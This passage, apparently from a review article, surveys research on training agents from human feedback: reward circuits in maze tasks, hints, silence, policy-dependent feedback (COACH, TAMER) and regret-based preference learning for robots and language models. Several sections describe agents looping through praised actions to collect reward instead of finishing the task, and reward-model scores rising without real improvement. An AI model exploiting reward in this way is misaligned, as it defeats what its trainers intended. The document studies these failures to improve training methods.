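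The same trap can arise without any planning. Suppose an agent can press one of two levers and starts with an estimate of 0 for each. It presses the left lever. The trainer thinks this is a poor choice but gives it 0.3 for trying. The left lever now has a positive estimate and the right lever still has 0, so an agent that always picks the highest estimate will press the left one again. Unless the trainer starts to punish the left lever, the agent will never discover that the right one would have earned it 1. A first response of −0.3 would have made it switch at once.

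An initial reward estimate of zero is neutral only if feedback averages about zero. When trainers mostly praise, zero is a low estimate for anything the agent has not tried. A low discount factor does not solve this problem, because the agent in the example already compares only immediate rewards.

The evidence that praise caused the slowdown in the maze is indirect. Maps of the frog's estimates fit the explanation, since cells far from its path often still had their starting value of 0. But among the 19 trainers in this group, more praise was not clearly associated with less success. The new version also made far fewer updates per step, typically 589 instead of 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, because four times as many updates would have extended the full search by less than one step.

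Knox and Stone argue in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* that fixing this by starting with high estimates, so that the agent tries everything before settling down, would wear out a human trainer. The agent would spend a long time doing things the trainer had discouraged and would seem unable to learn. The reward model also changes with every key press. Resetting the estimates each time would throw away what the agent had learned, and setting them high only once would soon stop having any effect. In their 2014 article, they suggested starting at a rough estimate of the average reward but did not test it.

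Letting the task continue helped less once updates were local. In the maze, it made no clear difference to overall success. Among frogs that had completed a perfect run early on, four of 11 later got worse in the continuing version, compared with seven of nine in the version that ended at the water, but this difference may be due to chance. In the car task, which also used local updates, the continuing version was better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and at 0.99 it took about 153 fewer steps per attempt. But performance was best at 0.7 and fell at higher discount factors, with especially poor results above 0.9.

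### Adding a way to fail

A trainer in the original maze can also prevent positive circuits by punishing everything the frog does. Each step then lowers the frog's total reward, and reaching the water stops the losses. Knox and Stone did not want to build this into the algorithm, because it assumes that every ending is a success. A car journey can end at the destination or in a crash, and an agent punished throughout the drive might crash if that ended the journey sooner.

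They therefore added a black pit to the maze, nearer to the start than the water, and told trainers to keep the frog out of it. Constant punishment would now tend to drive the frog into the pit. The 59 trainers worked with either VI-TAMER or the version with local updates. Their task either ended when the frog reached the pit or the water, or continued afterwards. All the frogs had a discount factor of 0.99.

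VI-TAMER with a continuing task did best on every measure. The same algorithm did much worse when the task ended at the pit or the water, and far fewer frogs reached the water ten times (p < 0.0001). In that group, trainers who gave relatively more praise tended to have less successful frogs, though with 16 trainers this could be chance (p = 0.10). Local updates again did worse than VI-TAMER in the continuing task, but on at least one measure the difference could be chance.

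When the task ended at the pit or the water, however, more frogs reached the water ten times with local updates than with VI-TAMER's thorough planning (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. Similarly, among Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs and children, those that planned with a map of the surroundings completed the task less often than those that relied on trial and error. Learners whose estimates started at zero also tended to do better than those whose estimates started high, because the former got stuck on steps that had already earned praise and missed the more rewarding loop. In both studies, agents that were worse at maximising reward did better at the task, so improving the algorithm without changing its objective could make an agent fail.

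## Rewards used as hints about what to do next

When trainers use reward as guidance, standard learning algorithms still treat it as an evaluation of what the agent has just done, so a hint about the next action strengthens the previous one.

A short worked example shows the damage. Suppose the kitchen robot, Sophie, is at the shelf holding the eggs, and all its estimates are still zero. Its Q-learning algorithm moves an estimate 30% of the way towards each new result and uses a discount factor of 0.75.

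1. Sophie puts the eggs back on the shelf. The trainer wants it to pick up the bowl next and sends a reward of +1.
2. The algorithm credits the reward to the last action, so the estimate for putting the eggs down rises from 0 to 0.3. The estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0.
3. Sophie has no reason to prefer the bowl, chooses at random, and picks up the eggs again. This action leads back to a situation in which the robot can do something apparently worth 0.3, so its own estimate rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07.

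Picking up the eggs now looks better to the robot than picking up the bowl. From a single hint about the bowl, it has started to learn to pick up the eggs and put them down again. TAMER has the same weakness, because it credits each key press to actions that have already happened. Crediting every reward to the next action instead would replace one error with another, since the trainer's ordinary feedback on past actions would then be credited to the wrong ones.

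### Hints in the kitchen

Hints were detectable in the first kitchen study because trainers could click on an object before sending a reward. The instructions described such a reward as feedback about that object. The program recorded which object the trainer chose, but the learning algorithm ignored this information.

If trainers only wanted to judge the robot's last action, they should have given these rewards to the object it had just used. Eight of the 18 trainers gave fewer than half of them to that object. Some of the rewards for other objects could still have been late comments on earlier moves, so Thomaz and colleagues looked for rewards that could only be hints. They found that 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded a bowl or tray while it was sitting empty on the shelf in front of the robot, when the robot had done nothing with it that deserved praise.

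In interviews, many trainers said they had used object rewards to point out what the robot should use next. Others had not understood how the robot would treat these rewards. Many tried them early on and later stopped, some saying that the rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, because clicking on an object made no difference to what the robot learned.

The experiment shows that most people will give hints when they have an easy way to. It cannot show how many of their ordinary rewards were hints, because those rewards did not refer to any object. The clickable objects may also have encouraged people to give hints.

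Thomaz and Breazeal then built a version of the game with a separate channel for guidance. Trainers could point to an object, and the robot would look for an action involving it without counting the message as a reward. Trainers who had this channel taught the task faster and with fewer failed attempts. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) explains that the guidance improved the robot's exploration but left the task's rewards and the best policy unchanged. The channel therefore let a hint affect the choice it was meant for. Guidance may also have a drawback. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) notes that it makes an agent's skills more focused but less diverse.

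### Reward as a message

Hints are one sign that people use reward to tell an agent something. Ho and colleagues claim more broadly that people use reward and punishment mostly to communicate, and seldom to reinforce behaviour. When parents give a toddler candy for using the toilet, they may want the child to conclude that using the toilet is right, rather than that it is a good way to get candy.

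The virtual-dog experiments compared reward-maximisers with *action-signalling* learners, which treat feedback as evidence about the policy their teacher has in mind. An action-signalling learner starts with a list of possible policies, 2,592 of them in one version, and updates the probability of each one after every piece of feedback:

P(policy | feedback so far) ∝ P(policy) × P(f₁ | policy) × P(f₂ | policy) × …

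Each f is one reward or punishment, and its probability also depends on where the dog was and what it did. Praise for a step makes policies that include it more probable, and punishment makes them less probable.

The two kinds of learner behave the same way when there is a single choice to make, such as whether to press a lever. They behave differently when a trainer's praise lets a learner gain more reward than it loses by going round in a circuit, as most people's praise did, because an action-signalling learner can still use that praise to work out the route to the house.

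When the researchers asked, 35 of 39 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so participants had not simply assumed that the dogs would find the punishments too unpleasant. The choice of rewards made little difference. In a version with shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, 36 of 40 people created a positive circuit, compared with 35 of 40 in a version with only scolding and praise.

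Trainers could also have used a method that works for both kinds of learner. Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who rewarded the dog only for entering the house and punished it for stepping into the garden or walking backwards. These teachers succeeded with every type of learner in the experiment. Simulated teachers who praised each correct step succeeded mainly with action-signalling learners, and real trainers got similar results.

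These results are strong evidence that people don't design their feedback for a reward-maximiser. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, only one of the 39 participants gave feedback in a pattern that would suit such a learner. The evidence that people intend their feedback as a message is weaker, because a trainer who praises good steps without thinking about how the dog will use the praise would create the same circuits.

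Not everyone used feedback to signal correct actions. When the researchers grouped the 39 participants by their feedback, 17 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, but another 17 rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Neither model predicted this. These people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first. The participants were training cartoon dogs and children, and none of the experiments presented the learner as a robot or an AI system.

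*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) also argues that learners should treat feedback as a message, whatever their teachers intend. In its example, Allen's mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. The praise stops when Allen graduates, but he keeps writing them because he has come to find them satisfying. If he had treated the praise only as a reward to collect, he would eventually have had no reason to continue. Teachers usually want the behaviour they encourage to last after they have gone, and it can last only if the learner works out what the feedback was for.

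### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Their method, called Advise, reads praise as the label "right" and punishment as the label "wrong". For each action in each state, it counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones to get a difference, Δ. If a label is correct with probability C, then:

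P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives an 80% probability that the action is right, two give 94% and three give 98%. One label of each kind leaves it at 50%. More praise makes the agent more certain but doesn't add to its return, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop of praised actions.

The agent also learns from the game's score, which gives a second estimate of the chance that each action is best. Advise multiplies the two estimates. Suppose that, based on the score, left has a 60% chance of being best and right has 40%, but the trainer has labelled going right as correct once. With C at 0.8, the estimate from feedback is 20% for left and 80% for right. The products are 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right, so the agent goes right 73% of the time.

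Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of a human trainer. They compared it with an agent that turned the labels into extra rewards. A score of zero meant no improvement over learning without feedback. When every move received a correct label, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the other agent scored 0.54 and 0.11. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise still led by 0.21 to 0.14 in Pac-Man and 0.16 to 0.03 in Frogger. Advise did slightly worse than the other agent in Pac-Man when half the moves received labels and 80% of these were correct, but the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also helped Advise by giving it a figure for how reliable the labels were. They tuned the other agent for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback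 got worse.

Cederborg and colleagues later replaced the simulated trainer with 26 people, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. An agent then played 1,000 games using their labels. On two boards, it averaged 462 and 413, compared with 426 and 354 for an agent without a teacher. An agent taught by a simulated trainer that knew one winning strategy averaged only 444 and 372. The researchers found that this trainer had marked some good moves as wrong because they belonged to a different winning strategy, while people could approve of moves from several strategies.

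These experiments support using feedback as evidence, but they do not solve the problem of hints. Advise treats each label as referring to the action the agent has just performed, so a "right" meant for the bowl would still be applied to the eggs. Pac-Man also paused briefly after each move so that people could judge it, which left little doubt about what each label referred to.

Positive bias causes another problem because Advise uses a single accuracy figure, C, for both good and bad actions. Suppose a lenient trainer approves 90% of good moves and 50% of bad ones, which makes the labels 70% accurate if good and bad moves are equally common. A "right" from this trainer should raise the probability that a move is good from 50% to only 64%, while a "wrong" should lower it to 17%. With C at 0.7, Advise would calculate 70% and 30%, giving too much weight to the trainer's praise and too little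 to the criticism.

### What silence means

Advise learns nothing about the trainer's wishes from moves that receive no label. This may waste a lot of information, since Cederborg's participants stayed silent about 30% of the time. A trainer who dislikes punishing may say nothing after a mistake, and a learner designed to account for this could treat the silence as criticism.

Loftin and colleagues built a learner that does this, called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). It assumes that the trainer first decides whether an action was right, with a small chance of error, ε. The trainer then either responds or stays silent. The chance of silence is μ₊ if the trainer thinks the action was right and μ₋ if the trainer thinks it was wrong. Therefore:

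P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the trainer misjudges 5% of actions. A trainer who mostly punishes stays silent after 90% of the actions that seem right and 10% of those that seem wrong. The chance of silence is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 after a right action, and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 after a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, silence raises the probability that the action was right from 50% to 86%:

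0.5 × 0.86 / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.86

If the trainer instead mostly praises, silence has a 14% chance of following a right action and an 86% chance of following a wrong one, so it lowers the probability that the action was right from 50% to 14%. A second silence after the same action would lower it to about 3%. If the trainer praises and punishes equally often, silence gives no information and the probability stays at 50%.

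SABL must be given the trainer's habit in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers it during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which actions are right in some situations, I-SABL can infer the habit from how the trainer responded to right and wrong actions there. If right actions usually brought praise and wrong ones usually brought silence, the trainer probably prefers to praise, and I-SABL can treat silence in other situations as evidence that the action was wrong.

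Loftin and colleagues tested both versions online with volunteers, many of whom had experience of training dogs. The volunteers taught a cartoon dog to run towards rats that appeared at 12 points around the edge of the screen. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified how the volunteers gave feedback. In 125 of 227 training sessions, people usually praised correct actions and stayed silent after mistakes. In 93 they usually responded to both, and in only six did they usually punish mistakes and stay silent after correct actions. Paid online workers combined praise with silence much less often. In 151 of their 178 sessions with the dog, they usually responded to both correct actions and mistakes.

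The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as numerical reward. One ignored silence, and the other counted it as zero. SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the others. The researchers had set SABL to assume equal praise and punishment, which makes silence uninformative, so its advantage came from differences other than interpreting silence. These included treating feedback as evidence and using only the last response to each action, which let trainers correct mistakes.

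The second study is a better test of learning from silence. I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two reached 75% accuracy at about the same speed, and I-SABL did better only later, once it had enough feedback to infer the trainer's habit. The study was small, and only 26 of its 43 participants completed a session. Many of them were used to training dogs with praise, so the study may also overstate how much I-SABL would help with other trainers.

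Simulations show what happens when a learner gets the habit wrong. In a larger grid, the learner had to work out which of 192 policies a simulated trainer wanted. Loftin and colleagues counted the average number of steps it took:

| Learner's assumption | Trainer mostly praises | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct habit | 65 | 51 |
| None at first; infers the habit | 69 | 76 |
| Equal praise and punishment | 153 | 191 |
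| Opposite habit | usually failed | usually failed |

A learner that assumes silence means approval keeps strengthening its own errors when the trainer doesn't criticise them. Ignoring silence makes learning slower but is much safer than misreading it.

Telling trainers what silence will mean is another option, but it can make their feedback less useful. Cederborg and colleagues told half their participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The agent's average scores were 447 and 371 with the first group's labels, 459 and 410 with the second group's, and 462 and 413 with labels given without any instruction about silence.

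I-SABL also assumes that a trainer's habit stays the same throughout a session. This held for about 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, judging by comparing their first and second halves. The most common change was from praise with silence to a mixture of praise and punishment. One participant overlooked early mistakes because the dog was "new" to the task, then began punishing mistakes once it had learned what to do. This trainer's silence could easily follow a mistake at first, but later it more likely meant that the dog had done nothing wrong.

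## Feedback that depends on how well the learner already performs

The trainer who excused a "new" dog's mistakes and later punished them was judging the same behaviour by two standards. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether trainers in general do this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could explain this. The researchers therefore compared people's responses to the same step, varying only what the learner had done before it.

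Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing some green ones. The instructions described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and participants watched examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route around them. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (the strongest punishment) to 50 (the strongest reward).

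The dog followed a script. On its first two walks it behaved as described, but on the third walk every dog took the alright route. The first step of that walk received this feedback:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. Feedback to the bad dogs differed clearly from feedback to each of the other groups (p < 0.01), but feedback to the alright and good groups did not differ clearly. Participants varied a lot. Some punished even a bad dog that had just improved, which pulled the mean for bad dogs well below the median.

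The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's record, but it does not show exactly what standard people use. If participants had compared the step only with the dog's usual behaviour, an alright dog doing what it always did should have received about zero, not −18.3. They may have been losing patience with a dog that took the detour for a third time, or partly comparing the step with the best route.

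### The advantage of an action

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback resembles the *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning that measures how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is its average return if it follows that policy from state s onward.

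Suppose a learner can choose between three actions with returns of 0, 5 and 10. The advantage of each action depends on what the learner usually does:

| Learner's habit | Average return | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Picks each equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always picks the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 when the learner always picks the worst action and −5 when it always picks the best. A trainer who gives feedback this way can praise each improvement and later punish the same action once the learner can do better.

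Praise for the best action also fades as it becomes a habit. If the learner picks the best action half the time and the worst otherwise, the best action has an advantage of 5. At 90% the advantage is 1, and at 99% it is 0.1. This saves effort, because the trainer doesn't need to keep praising a learner that has already learned. But trainers cannot see the learner's policy, so they have to estimate it by watching.

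### How a fixed standard causes unlearning

TAMER predicts the trainer's reward for each action as if the trainer's standard never changed. Suppose the learner in the example starts with the worst action, then earns +5 for trying the middle action and +10 for trying the best. TAMER learns to predict these rewards and settles on the best action.

The trainer's praise now fades to 1 or 2 points as the best action becomes routine. TAMER lowers its prediction for the best action because the praise is weaker. Its prediction for the middle action stays at 5 because the agent no longer takes it. Once the prediction for the best action drops below 5, the agent switches to the middle one. The trainer, who now expects better, responds with −5, and the agent has to learn the best action again. If the middle action had received +5 and −5 equally often, TAMER would have averaged them to about zero, which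 is wrong for both the beginner and the expert.

A trainer who stops pressing keys altogether would cause the same drop in versions of TAMER that count silence as a reward of zero, but not in the 2009 version.

Griffith and colleagues' Advise method, which treats feedback as evidence about which action is right, has a similar weakness. If a trainer called the middle action "right" early on and "wrong" later, the two judgements would cancel out, leaving the action with an estimated 50% chance of being right.

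MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they first trained the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, rewarding it with many rapid presses. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward. The single press was a weaker reward than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying below that for moving.

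TAMER does not always fail in this way. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the best action always has the highest advantage, whatever the learner's current policy. TAMER would therefore choose correctly if its predictions kept up with the trainer's changing feedback. It had difficulty with advantage feedback in their simulation, but they note that it did well in another experiment.

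### How COACH uses feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers whose standards change. It does not predict the trainer's reward, but uses each piece of feedback to adjust the policy directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, Δθ is the change in θ, α scales each change, and f is the trainer's feedback. π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent has just taken, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that would raise this probability fastest. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, and punishment makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) makes each update larger for rare actions, which compensates for how seldom the agent takes them.

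Weak praise still strengthens an action slightly, and giving no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. A COACH robot rewarded once for staying still would be more likely to stay still the next time, however strong the earlier rewards were.

COACH converges if the trainer's feedback satisfies, on average:

f = Q(s, a) − v(s)

COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, for any term v(s) that does not depend on the action. Feedback equal to the advantage satisfies this condition because V(s) is the same for every action in a state.

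### When extra praise cancels out

A trainer who adds the same amount of praise to every action changes only v(s), so on average the extra praise has no effect. Suppose an agent goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, and θ is the probability of going left. If the trainer adds 2 points to the feedback for every action, each left turn pushes θ up by an extra 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, and each right turn pushes it down by an extra 2 / 0.2 = 10. Left turns are four times as common, so the average push is 2 in each direction, and the two cancel.

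Extra praise for only some actions does not cancel out. Suppose turning right is really 1 point better than turning left, so accurate feedback pushes the agent towards right by 1 point on average. If the trainer softens criticism of left turns by 2 points but judges right turns accurately, the average push becomes 1 point towards left, and the agent learns the wrong action. If the trainer softens it by only half a point, the agent still learns to go right, but at half the speed. Leniency that applies to mistakes but not to correct actions therefore teaches the wrong action only if it exceeds the real difference between the actions.

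The cancellation also assumes that the agent picks actions at random according to its policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) report that both the original COACH and their own version always took the most probable action, which makes the agent's behaviour easier for a trainer to judge. The agent in the example would then always go left, and every extra point of praise would strengthen that habit, because the agent would never go right and receive the larger push in the other direction.

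In tasks that end, surplus praise can also lead COACH to favour delay, as it did for Kermitbot. The practical version of COACH applies each press to earlier actions as well, through a fading record of recent behaviour called an *eligibility trace*. An action that keeps the task going can then receive extra praise from later steps, while an action that finishes the task cannot.

### Trials on a robot and in Minecraft

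MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, including following the ball, hiding from it, and going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. In the back-and-forth task, learning about the cylinder made TAMER forget some of what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course.

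For the other combined behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and gave a single +4 for the whole sequence. COACH applied this reward to a long stretch of past actions. TAMER failed because it credited only what had happened less than a second before. COACH may therefore have done better in these trials partly because of its longer memory, rather than because it treats feedback as an advantage. The only trainer was also one of the researchers, who deliberately used fading praise.

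Deep COACH, Arumugam and colleagues' version of COACH, uses a neural network to learn from raw images. They tested it in Minecraft, where the agent had to walk to a gold block in a ten-by-ten room or patrol the edge of the room. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. A neural-network version of TAMER also reached the block reliably but kept stopping on patrol. The original COACH did poorly on both tasks and sometimes got stuck on one action, regardless of how much feedback it received.

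Feedback became less frequent as the agents improved, which is consistent with fading praise. But the two trainers had again co-written the paper, and most of their early feedback on the gold-block task was punishment, whereas most of the ordinary trainers in the kitchen and Tetris studies favoured reward. These trials show that COACH can learn quickly from people who know how it works, but they provide little evidence about how it copes with people who hold back criticism.

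Deep COACH also stores old feedback and trains on it repeatedly. It corrects for how much more or less likely each stored action has become, but it does not change the feedback. Praise given for the middle action when the learner was a beginner can therefore still strengthen that action after the learner has become an expert. Arumugam and colleagues saw brief lapses in behaviour after the agent trained on stored experience. They attributed these to forgetting, a common problem in neural networks, and did not test whether outdated praise contributed.

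### Trainers who give other kinds of feedback

A designer cannot be sure that a trainer will give advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues also analysed COACH with two other kinds of feedback. In one, the trainer rewards only the immediate result of each action. In the other, the trainer sends 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one.

They found that COACH can settle on a poor policy with either of these because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 10, so the agent should go right. COACH behaves as if the discount factor were 1, which makes left worth 14, so it goes left. The paper's abstract makes the same criticism for advantage feedback, but its own analysis concludes that COACH should converge in that case.

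Their fix, E-COACH (episodic COACH), multiplies each piece of feedback by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. It then applies that feedback with equal weight to every earlier action in the attempt. On average, this produces the same updates as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising return. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback. It also performed well with all three in a simulated ten-by-ten grid, where a program supplied perfectly consistent feedback.

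Because E-COACH adds up future feedback, it can also learn to follow positive circuits. The proof for correct-or-incorrect feedback assumes that an agent that always acts correctly can keep collecting 1s forever, which isn't true if the task ends at the goal, as in the original version of Kermitbot's maze. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 correct steps to the water are worth 17.4 points, but endlessly stepping forward and back is worth about 50. E-COACH copes with more kinds of feedback than COACH, but the designer still has to let the task continue after the goal or make sure that wrong steps are penalised.

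### Preferences based on regret

Comparisons partly solve the problem of changing standards. If a rater compares two replies to the same prompt, a higher standard lowers the value of both equally, so it should not change which one the rater prefers. This reasoning does not apply in the same way when people compare short clips of behaviour that begin or end in different places, as they did for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots.

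The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far its actions fell short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards + V\*(end)]

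V\* is the return from a position if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and loses a point with every step, so V\*(start) is −5. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so under the usual model a person is equally likely to prefer either one. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Under the regret model, there is about a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip.

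Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Participants learned to play a delivery game in which a van had to reach its destination without hitting a sheep, then compared pairs of short clips from the game. The regret model predicted their choices somewhat better. It typically gave the choice a person made a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). Both models produced a good driver with enough data, but the regret model needed fewer preferences.

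Regret, like advantage feedback, measures actions against a standard, but that standard is the best possible policy, which does not change as the learner improves. The regret model would therefore not predict the results of the virtual-dog experiment, where people judged the same step differently depending on the dog's record. Both findings suggest that people compare actions with alternatives, but they differ on which alternatives people use.

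### What happens if the wrong model is assumed

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what goes wrong if people judge by regret but a designer assumes they judge by summed reward. The program then treats the scores it learns as rewards, when they are actually estimates of each action's advantage relative to the best possible policy.

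The mistake would be harmless if the estimates were perfect. The best action in each state would score 0 and every other action would score less, so no loop could yield a net gain and the agent would choose the same actions with any discount factor. Learning could even be faster, because the immediate score would show which action is best.

Real estimates are imperfect, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the scale. If the learned scores are all half a point too high, a loop of good actions earns half a point per step, and an agent that plans ahead may never finish the task. If the scores are too low, the agent may end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. A positive circuit can therefore arise even when the trainer is not generous.

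Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs with artificial preferences, comparing agents that planned ahead using the learned scores with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop's total was positive or negative and whether the ideal policy would finish the task. The problem shrank when they included clips that ran past the end of the task, where every further step earned zero, because these clips helped to set the scale.

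Language-model training often avoids the problem by treating each reply as the final step. The model then learns to give the highest-scoring reply, and the calculation is the same whether the score represents a reward or an advantage. The difference would matter if developers used the scores to plan over a whole conversation, because an arbitrary shift in the scores could teach a chatbot to prolong conversations or cut them short.

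### Learning a policy from regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, developed a method that assumes regret from the start and needs no reward model. It relies on a result for agents that are rewarded for keeping some randomness in their behaviour. For the best policy of this kind, the advantage of an action is:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

Here α is a constant that controls how random the policy is. Because a policy's probabilities determine its advantages, the program can adjust the policy directly until it predicts people's choices. For example, with α = 1 and no discounting, if the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in clip B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the products are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. The predicted probability that a person will choose A is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If the person chooses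 B, training makes the actions in B more likely relative to those in A. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of this method, in which each clip is a single action and both start from the same state.

When trained on artificial preferences based on regret, the method beat the alternatives on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks if it had direct readings of objects' positions. When it learned from images, it took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 hours for a method that learned a reward model first. These results show that the method works if preferences follow regret, but they don't show that people's preferences do.

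Results with real human preferences were mixed. On a simulated walking task, the method scored 48, while two alternatives scored 72 and 77. On a hopping task, it scored 109, while the alternatives scored 89 and 87. Hejna and colleagues suspect the method did badly on the walking task because a single person had labelled the clips using rules planned in advance.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticises methods that treat every clip as if the best possible policy had produced it. If a clip goes badly because a weak agent was in control, such a method may attribute the failure to bad luck in the environment. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each clip and using this when calculating regret.

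Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to language models. They argue that people judging unfinished reasoning imagine how it will continue, so optimistic and pessimistic raters may prefer different unfinished solutions. Their method therefore accounts for the policy that produced the text, and they report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference data.

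If this account is right, raters might judge the same half-finished proof more favourably when they believe a capable model is writing it. With the virtual dogs, people judged the same step more harshly when the dog had a better record, which suggests the opposite effect. Better benchmark results cannot show which effect is stronger in real raters, because a training method can work well even if it misdescribes how people judge.

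### When a reward model becomes outdated

A reward model can also become inaccurate even if people's standards stay the same. It usually learns from replies that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, but the replies change as training continues. Its scores may then keep rising while people see no improvement.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even an unlimited number of comparisons of the original kind may not solve this problem. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly has to be more accurate on some replies than on others, and standard training makes it most accurate on the old replies.

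Their repair gives more weight to old comparisons between replies that the current model is still likely to produce:

weight = [π_now(winner) × π_now(loser)] / [π_start(winner) × π_start(loser)]

If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write the winning reply and twice as likely to write the losing one, the comparison counts six times as much. If it is half as likely to write each, the comparison counts a quarter as much. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with these weights several times during training, without collecting new judgments. In tests on summarisation and chatbot replies, this worked better than standard methods, including DPO.

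The full formula also includes the probability that people prefer the winner. This probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels out only if people would still make the same choice. If raters' preferences have since changed, the weights make the reward model fit outdated judgments more closely, and developers need new judgments.

### Do raters' standards change as language models improve?

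Changing standards could affect ratings and thumbs up or down more than comparisons. Suppose a user gives a thumbs up to a clear but unremarkable answer when chatbots often make mistakes, then a thumbs down to the same answer a year later, when most answers are better. A reward model trained on both responses receives contradictory labels, much as TAMER does for the middle action. If the user instead compared that answer with another answer to the same question, they would prefer the same one both times, unless they had also changed their mind about what makes an answer good.

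Direct evidence of such shifts among people who rate language models is scarce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed that distressing work can change raters' choices, note that the closest earlier research on rater disagreement mostly concerns fairly stable differences between people, and less often changes within one person during the work.

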